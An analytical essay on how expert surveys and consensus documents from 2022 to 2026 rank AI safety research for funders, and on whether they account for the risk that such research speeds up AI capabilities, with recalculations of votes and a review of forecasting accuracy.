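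### What a third score could change

Suppose respondents had also rated the harm from acceleration, A, in the same units as importance, with zero for no harm. Money that speeds up work in an area speeds up its side effects too, so tractability should multiply both:

adjusted promise = tractability × (importance − A)

The values of A below are invented. The other figures are from the survey.

| Area | Promise | Invented A | Adjusted promise |
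|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling | 21.25 | 1.5 | 14.9 |
| Weapons evaluations | 20.22 | 1.0 | 15.9 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | 0.5 | 17.6 |

The order is reversed. It would have stayed the same if all three areas had an A of 1, so the extra question is useful only if experts think some areas speed up AI more than others. Near the top of the list, small differences would be enough to change the order. Assuming the area it is compared with causes no harm, emergence would fall below work on monitoring agents with an A of 0.4, and below confidential computing, which protects models from theft and ranked 23rd, with an A of a little over 1.3.

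Subtracting the harm also allows negative scores. If A were larger than importance, the area would be harmful on balance, and high tractability would make it worse because the money would do more damage. Multiplying by a third rating from 1 to 5 would instead give even a harmful area a positive score. An area rated 5 for importance and tractability but 1, the worst rating, for side effects would score 25, ahead of a harmless area rated 2 for both importance and tractability, which would score 20.

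### Reasons to leave the question out

Specialists in a research area may be poor judges of how it affects the pace of AI. A specialist in cyber evaluations can say what $10 million would pay for, but estimating acceleration also requires a view of what limits AI progress and what developers would do without the research. With three or four raters per area, one rater with an unusual theory of acceleration could move an area twenty places in the ranking.

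Experts also find related questions hard. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Its 272 participants disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about some other risks. The paper attributes this to the absence of past cases from which to estimate how often such things happen, and there are likewise no agreed past measurements of acceleration from safety research.

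Research areas may also be too broad to rate as a whole. Habryka told Cotra that the effect of a training project depended on its budget, and several of the 80,000 Hours experts thought the effect depended on whether a team published its work. Two projects in the same area can differ more in their effects than two areas do. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire avoids this problem by asking about a single project.

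The survey was also long, at about ten minutes per category, and about 90% of the people invited didn't take part. Asking another question about each area would probably have meant even fewer ratings.

Finally, IAPS was writing for charities worried about AI catastrophe and also for government agencies. Many officials want AI to advance faster and would count acceleration as a benefit, so a single score that treated it as a harm would be useless to them.

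These are good reasons to keep acceleration out of the promise score, but weaker reasons not to ask about it at all. IAPS could have sent a short second form asking which of the 15 areas it named as most promising were likely to make AI more capable, and how. It could then have published the answers in a separate column, so that readers could weigh them as they liked and see which areas needed a closer look. Most respondents to AE Studio's survey rejected a ban on alignment research that might advance capabilities, so such a column might not have put many people off those areas.

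### Other expert studies from 2026

Direct questions about acceleration are also hard to find in more recent studies. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts, held a workshop, and ranked areas of AI security by importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance, and an open library of security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

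Much of this work is unlikely to speed up AI, and better protection against theft could slow down whoever would have stolen a model. One exception is research on getting AI to write more secure code, which ranked fifth for importance. A model that makes fewer security mistakes is better at programming, and AI companies now use such models to build their next ones. The experts may well have been right to rank this research so highly, but a funder could not tell from either ranking that it could also speed up AI.

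*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks dangers rather than ways of dealing with them, so a funder can't use it to weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks. The paper proposes another Delphi study to rate the effectiveness and tractability of possible measures. Those are close to the two qualities IAPS measured, and a study limited to them would also leave out whether the measures speed up dangerous capabilities.

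*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) comes closer. The interviewers asked AI researchers about the risks of AI that speeds up AI research, then about possible mitigations, including "Could the mitigations cause more harm than good?" This is close to asking whether the net effect is good or bad, and interviewees could explain their answers. But the question covers every kind of harm, so an interviewee could answer it at length without mentioning acceleration.

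### The 2026 summit survey

The IAPS survey listed only technical areas, so respondents couldn't say that the money should go to something else. In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, were asked which of 14 kinds of work most needed significantly more resources. The list included non-technical work such as advocacy and policy, and respondents could choose up to three options. The organisers published results from the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. Only 15%, or about nine people, chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth.

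This result isn't strong evidence that attendees rejected the work IAPS had ranked. If everyone had used all three choices and spread them evenly, each kind of work would have received votes from 21% of respondents, or about 12 people. Technical research fell short of that by three or four people. Attendees may also have thought it valuable but already well funded. In the IAPS survey, 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability, and someone could do that and still give all three summit votes to policy and advocacy without contradicting themselves.

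The votes also don't show how many people were worried about acceleration. One attendee wanted much more effort on slowing or pausing AI. Another said that most AI safety fellowships work as internship programmes for the AI companies, but considered this "fine". Both comments touch on the pace of AI, but votes for technical research don't capture either view.

After the organisers posted the results, one commenter objected that they had invited people who largely shared one cluster of views, which the commenter guessed made up about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The reading list included memos by prominent members of that cluster arguing for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 attendees polled wanted more resources for that problem. The commenter thought the result mostly amplified existing voices.

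An organiser replied that attendees' own votes had soon determined which memos got the most attention. The organiser added that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, but didn't have full data on this. Another commenter listed five groups outside the main cluster, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people close to Anthropic. An attendee thought that roughly half of the five were decently represented.

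Those groups would probably answer a direct question about acceleration very differently. Campaigners for a pause are likely to see more harm in acceleration than academics do, so the result would have depended heavily on how many of each took part. Cotra tried to deal with this in 2023 by choosing people from each school of thought.

The first commenter also found the questions about resources ambiguous. Some attendees may have assumed a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one cause means less for another. IAPS avoided this problem by specifying a sum.

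### Dual uses in the Singapore Consensus

Experts can also set priorities by agreeing on a text. The *Singapore Consensus* lists worthwhile research without scoring it. Its draft was revised in response to comments from attendees at an April 2025 meeting, which drew more than 100 people from 11 countries. A second edition followed a May 2026 meeting with participants from 13 countries.

Both editions label some research an "area of mutual interest", meaning that rival companies or countries could share it without losing much. One example from 2026 is a filter that removes instructions for biological weapons from training data, since no developer gains from having them there. The label is a useful clue about acceleration, though it wasn't designed to measure it. If a company would willingly give a method to a competitor, the method probably doesn't make models much more powerful. Experts might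 also find it easier to judge whether a company would share a method than to estimate how many days of acceleration it causes.

The clue can be misleading, because a discovery that helps every developer equally speeds up the whole field without giving any of them an advantage. Public benchmarks may have this effect.

The 2025 edition cautioned about sharing methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities. The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition omitted this caution, but said that better evaluations might be critical within months, because models had become much better at cyberattacks and some developers could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse.

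The 2026 writers added a different warning, about scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They had recommended this research in 2025 without the warning. In 2026 they still recommended it but urged researchers to beware of "safetywashing", citing Ren and colleagues' paper. They pointed out that developers could use the same methods to build systems more capable than people can reliably monitor. They also called for measurements of whether automated safety research is keeping pace with automated capabilities research, which would be direct evidence about differential progress.

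It isn't clear how many participants shared the concern about scalable oversight. A consensus text may include a warning because most participants consider it important, or because one person proposed it and nobody objected. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the safetywashing paper, contributed to both editions. The 2026 writers say that contributors disagreed about how to prioritise the research. A vote on each item would have shown how much they disagreed.

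### Who might use the rankings

IAPS told its respondents that their answers would help guide funders, from charities to government agencies. O'Brien and colleagues don't name a funder that had used the ranking, and it is unclear whether any has used it since. Open Philanthropy was already supporting similar work, and had opened its second call for evaluations three months before IAPS published. Funders may even have influenced the ranking, because grants help researchers write the kind of papers that led IAPS to invite them.

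A funder using the ranking should check IAPS's advice against the scores. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, a web summary of the results, advises funders with less than $10 million to support evaluations of dangerous capabilities, multi-agent research and "scalable oversight tools". The first two ranked well, but the survey's five scalable oversight areas came 32nd, 43rd, 47th, 63rd and 69th out of 76. IAPS may have meant tools for monitoring agents, which came fourth. A funder who took the phrase literally would be paying for research that the Singapore writers later warned about and that IAPS's respondents had rated as only moderately promising.

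IAPS also recommends that the US Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) consider funding the top areas directly. Cotra knew about the risk of acceleration and asked a panel about it before spending any money. But an official who receives a list of promising areas may never have heard of this risk, and the scores would not reveal it. The agency could still address it when choosing projects, as NSF did in 2023 by excluding proposals that improved safety mainly through better general performance.

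## How the panels, questions and ways of combining answers compare

Between 2022 and 2026, seven groups asked informed people about the value of AI safety work or its side effects. Only Cotra, at Open Philanthropy, did so to decide whether to spend money.

| Who asked | Who answered | Question, shortened | Answer scale | Method of combining | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | Researchers, about their own projects | Does the project also advance capabilities? | Two written answers, four boxes | None | No known funder requires the form |
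| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | 11 of 22 anonymous experts | Should someone worried about AI take a job that advances capabilities? | Free text | None | Career advice |
| Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023 | Five people | Should researchers publish interpretability findings? | Free text | None | A voluntary rule, written by the organisers |
| Cotra, 2023 | 30 of 47 senior people working on AI risk | Would this RFP be positive or negative? | Five steps of confidence | Count of votes | Two calls for proposals, with $25 million for benchmarks |
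| AE Studio, 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Is it wrong to do alignment research that might advance capabilities? | Five steps of agreement | Share choosing each step | An argument for methods that improve both |
| IAPS, 2025 | 53 of 515 specialists | How important and how tractable is each research area? | Two ratings from 1 to 5 | Product of two averages | A ranking, with no known use by a funder |
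| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 attendees | Which kinds of work need significantly more resources? | Up to three of 14 options | Count of votes | A published tally |

None of the organisers asked for a probability, a number of days or the size of a harm. IAPS and the summit's organisers didn't ask about acceleration at all.

Most of these panels consisted of people who already worried about AI, and many such people regard faster progress as harmful. AI researchers in general are more divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues, and asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. A panel drawn from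 this group might have approved Cotra's plan by an even larger margin, but some members would have counted the acceleration as a benefit, so their votes would not be evidence that better measurement is worth the harm of acceleration.

### Recalculating the 2023 vote

Cotra published the totals, so anyone can combine them differently. Eleven people were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative, and 17 didn't reply.

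Even if all 17 had been opposed, the 25 supporters would still have been a majority (53%) of the 47 people invited, assuming they were sincere and Cotra chose the right people. Seven more opponents from outside the list would have produced a tie.

Scoring the answers from −2 for "negative" to +2 for "positive" gives an average of

(11 × 2 + 14 × 1 + 4 × 0 − 1 × 1) / 30 = 35/30, or about 1.2

The average is slightly better than "lean positive". But it treats the steps as equal distances, when they show how confident each person was relative to how confident they usually are. The published totals are therefore consistent with different average probabilities that the plan was good. If "positive" meant a 95% chance, "lean positive" 75% and "lean negative" 25%, the average would be 77%. Cotra's instructions also allowed for someone who never goes much above 55% on such questions. For a panel of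 people like that, the three answers might mean 55%, 52% and 48%, and the average would be 53%.

Neither average takes account of how large the effects might be. Let each of the 25 supporters stand for a benefit of 1, the opponent for a harm of h, and the other four for nothing. The average is then (25 − h)/30, which turns negative if h is above 25. That looks like a comfortable margin, but it treats every supporter as certain. If the plan instead has a probability p of doing 1 unit of good, and otherwise does h units of harm, its expected value is

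p − (1 − p)h

This turns negative once h exceeds p/(1 − p). The harm would have to be a little over three times as large as the benefit with the confident panel's 77%, but only about 1.1 times as large with the cautious panel's 53%.

Shared errors also reduce what the 30 answers are worth. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of r, the average of n answers is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

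n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between answers (r) is 0.3, the 30 answers are equivalent to about 3.1 independent ones. Replies from all 47 people would have raised that to only 3.2, and an infinitely large panel would reach 3.3. Nobody has measured r for this panel, and if it were 0.1, the 30 answers would be equivalent to 7.7 independent ones.

The formula also assumes that every pair of people is equally correlated. If the 30 people had come from six schools of thought, five from each, with a correlation of 0.3 within each school and none between them, their answers would be equivalent to 13.6 independent opinions. Cotra's effort to cover different schools was therefore probably more useful than a longer list would have been. The same formula narrows the gap between IAPS areas with few raters and those with many. At a correlation of 0.3, an area with three raters has the equivalent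 of 1.9 independent opinions, and the area with sixteen has 2.9.

The choice of decision rule matters too. These are the verdicts that six rules would have given on the same replies:

| Rule | Result in 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if a majority is opposed | 1 of 30 | Go ahead |
| Follow the median answer | Lean positive | Go ahead |
| Require support from most people who reply | 25 of 30 | Go ahead |
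| Require support from two-thirds of those invited | 25 of 47 | Stop |
| Require a firm "positive" from most people who reply | 11 of 30 | Stop |
| Let any opponent veto the plan | 1 opponent | Stop |

The rule in the top row, which Cotra's email pointed to, is lenient towards the project. The rules that would have stopped the project also have problems. Requiring approval from two-thirds of everyone invited counts people who were too busy to answer as opponents. A veto lets the most pessimistic panel member block the project alone, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Requiring a firm "positive" is harder to dismiss if a mistake could contribute to a catastrophe.

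### Asking for probabilities and sizes

A better form would ask each person how likely the project is to do more harm than good, how large the benefit would be if it went well, and how large the harm would be if it went badly. It could also ask how many days sooner the project would make powerful AI arrive. A funder could then calculate an expected value for each respondent without guessing what "lean positive" meant. Some experts can answer such questions. Christiano put the benefits of sharing capability information at five to ten times the harm from acceleration, and one of 80,000 Hours' experts estimated the effect of a single researcher in hours.

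Numerical answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others for the probability of this happening within 10, 20 or 50 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's in 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about every task, but 2116 when it was about automating every occupation. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the public's estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether people had seen examples of very unlikely events.

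Organisers can also misread numbers. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reported that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The report's wording changed after critics pointed out that the question hadn't asked for probabilities.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey of 2,778 researchers, takes two useful precautions. It has people think aloud while they answer draft questions, which exposes misunderstandings, and it gives different versions of a question to randomly assigned groups.

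### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer privately and see anonymous summaries of the group's answers between rounds, which gives them some of the benefits of discussion without letting the most senior or talkative person dominate.

The evidence for the Delphi method is fairly good, though much of it comes from simple laboratory tasks. Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Delphi groups did better than ordinary meetings in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured ways of running a group.

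Cotra's survey had only one round. The lone opponent's reasons were never made public, so the other 29 respondents probably had no chance to consider them. In a second round, Cotra could have shown everyone those reasons, along with Soares's doubt that anyone would act on a warning and Habryka's worry about expensive training runs. Some respondents might have changed their answers if the opponent had noticed something they had missed. If none did, Cotra would have had stronger grounds for going ahead.

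People may also move towards the majority simply because it is the majority. Their answers then look more certain but are less independent, which raises r in the formula above. The organiser should therefore publish both rounds and check whether people who changed their answers gave a reason.

A second round may not bring agreement either. In FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants spent several months giving forecasts and trying to persuade each other. After this, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

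### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's method gives more influence to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. An expert's weight is

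weight = calibration × information

Information is higher when the ranges are narrower. Calibration measures how closely the true values fall where the expert's probabilities imply. Over 20 questions, about one should fall below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. Cooke's measure of the mismatch is

D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, p is the expected share in each of the four places, and s is the actual share. An expert with counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 has a D of zero and a calibration score of 1. An overconfident expert with counts of 6, 5, 4 and 5 has a D of about 25. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly by chance about once in 70,000 times, so the overconfident one gets a calibration score of about 0.000014 and almost no influence, however narrow the ranges.

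Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting in 2017 on 33 professional studies, using most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies under Cooke's own scoring formula. The performance-weighted forecasts scored better because their ranges were narrower, although they were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones.

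Suitable test questions about acceleration are hard to find. An organiser could ask how many months will pass before models reach 80% on a new benchmark, or how many AI companies will report a score on it within a year. Someone who answered well would show that they understand how developers use benchmarks, but not necessarily that they can judge what would have happened without the benchmark.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, tournament participants' accuracy on 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Weighting forecasts by accuracy would therefore have done little to settle the disagreement between optimists and pessimists. Taking the median helped much more, raising accuracy about one standard deviation above a typical individual's.

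A good forecasting record doesn't remove a conflict of interest. In a later survey that asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, Cotra had the third-best forecasts. Cooke's method would presumably have given Cotra's opinion a lot of weight in 2023 too, even though Cotra was the one who wanted to launch the RFP.

### An independent organiser

Cotra chose the panel, wrote the case for the plan and could see who had given each answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a more cautious procedure. The group wrote to every researcher it could reach who had published in any of six venues, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paid people to take part and compared those who replied with those who didn't. It also checked whether people concerned about AI had been more likely to take part. Among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI, the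 median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

Cotra couldn't have hidden the topic, because people need to know what a plan is to judge it. But paying all 47 people $50 each would have cost $2,350, very little compared with the $25 million that followed, and might have raised the response rate. Cotra could also have reported the result excluding colleagues or grantees. If the two named Open Philanthropy employees were both supporters, removing them barely changes the result, leaving 23 supporters out of 28, or 82%. Only Cotra could repeat the calculation for grantees, because most of the individual answers are private.

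There is little direct evidence that an independent organiser would have received different answers. AI Impacts reports that invitations with different logos and affiliations had similar response rates, but this doesn't show whether the answers differed. Independence is also a matter of degree. Open Philanthropy helped fund the AI Impacts survey, though AI Impacts argues that such money was easy to find and gave it little reason to please anyone.

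### Forecasting acceleration directly

METR and FRI asked about acceleration much more precisely in a 2025 pilot. They asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress about growth in effective compute. METR defined the gain between two models as how many times more computing power the earlier model's developers would have needed to match the later model, given about three months to adapt their methods.

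Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. They also gave probabilities assuming that AI had reached certain abilities.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

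METR concluded that evidence about month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, but nearly all of the movement came from the superforecasters. The experts' median hardly changed, either because they already expected AI to reach this level or because they thought it would make little difference. With only eight experts, one or two people could also have moved the median.

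The superforecasters' median forecast was 8% without the assumption that AI reaches that level and 18% with it. A person who gave both answers could not consistently put the chance of AI reaching that level above about 44%, because 0.18 × 0.44 is already about 0.08. Medians don't have to follow this rule exactly, but the figures suggest that doubt about AI's future research ability explains a good part of the group's low forecast.

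Participants expected to learn little from RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks. Many already thought AI would beat human experts on it by 2027, so a high score wouldn't change their forecasts much. This makes the benchmark less useful to funders as a warning.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a greater likelihood of disasters on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Most of the experts took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent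 the worst outcomes. The two groups could therefore agree that a project would speed up AI and still give opposite answers when asked whether its net effect would be good or bad.

The pilot was about AI speeding up its own development, so it doesn't show whether experts can estimate the effect of safety research. A funder could adapt the format by asking for the same probability with and without a proposed benchmark. But the expected difference would be tiny for most projects, and some participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

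The forecast of a threefold speedup is still unresolved. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by about January 2027, so if it hasn't already begun, progress would have to speed up almost immediately. METR's November 2026 estimate of a twofold speedup is not directly comparable, because it covers only Anthropic, uses a different measure and compares recent progress with 2024 and 2025 rather than with 2018 to 2024.

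Expert opinion changed quickly after that estimate. Mowshowitz wrote that it had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. A twofold speedup from extra research labour was evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large gain, though Davidson thought such a shortage could still limit progress later.

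Experts who disagree about what mainly limits AI progress will give different estimates for the same safety project, even if they agree about what it will find. If computing power is the main limit, a new idea from interpretability may have to wait to be tested, and it barely changes the date of powerful AI. If good ideas are the main limit, the same idea could bring that date forward noticeably.

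Specialists' models of AI progress have the same weakness. The median date for fully automated coding in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved by three to five years within eight months. Most of the change came from revising how the automation of AI research was modelled, rather than from new evidence about AI.

### How well experts have forecast AI progress

Forecasts from several surveys can now be compared with actual outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the oldest of these surveys. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers the 421 forecasters mentioned above, most of whom were early in their careers and expected very capable AI soon. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its LEAP panel for regular forecasts, including those in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts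 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 8.6% (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Achieved in July 2025 |
| 421 forecasters, for the end of 2025 | FrontierMath, difficult mathematics: 40% | 40.7% |
| Same | SWE-bench Verified, software repairs: 88% | 80.9% |
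| Same | Cybench, cybersecurity contests: 62% | 82% |
| Same | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems: 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

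Most of the errors were underestimates of AI progress. The tournament's participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so their errors on AI weren't simply caution about technology. The programming result is weaker than it looks because, as a reader noted, the test had only 15 problems, and earlier models had collectively solved three of them already.

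The 2025 forecasters predicted benchmark results better than they predicted AI's effects outside benchmarks. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that models could give much help to people without expert training. For a funder worried about hazardous capabilities, this mistake matters more than missing a mathematics score by a few points.

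Experts also do poorly against simple methods. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a prediction of no change or a prediction that the current trend would continue. The median forecast may have done slightly better than predicting no change, but it didn't beat the trend. A funder asking about acceleration could therefore give the panel the existing trend and ask only for reasons to depart from it.

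Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to judge a forecast early. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The two task sets aren't directly comparable, but the January forecast now looks reasonable.

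A question's exact terms can also keep a forecast's score from reflecting what happened. In LEAP's second wave, the median expert gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. If AI helped to solve one of the problems in 2026, the solution could not count before 2028, so forecasters who gave a low probability for 2027 would still get a good score.

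Predictions of acceleration have an even more basic scoring problem, because experts disagree about how to measure acceleration. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show a speedup mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. A prediction of general acceleration could be right on those measures and wrong on others.

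The effect of a single project is even harder to forecast, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. Experts can't build a track record on this question unless funders run experiments, such as publishing some benchmarks and withholding others, and ask for predictions first. The expected effect is also far smaller than the errors in forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. A change of wording moved the answers in Grace and colleagues' survey by 17 years, while a typical safety project might move the arrival date by a day or less. A survey would have to ask directly how much a project changes the date, because the difference between two forecast dates would be almost entirely error.
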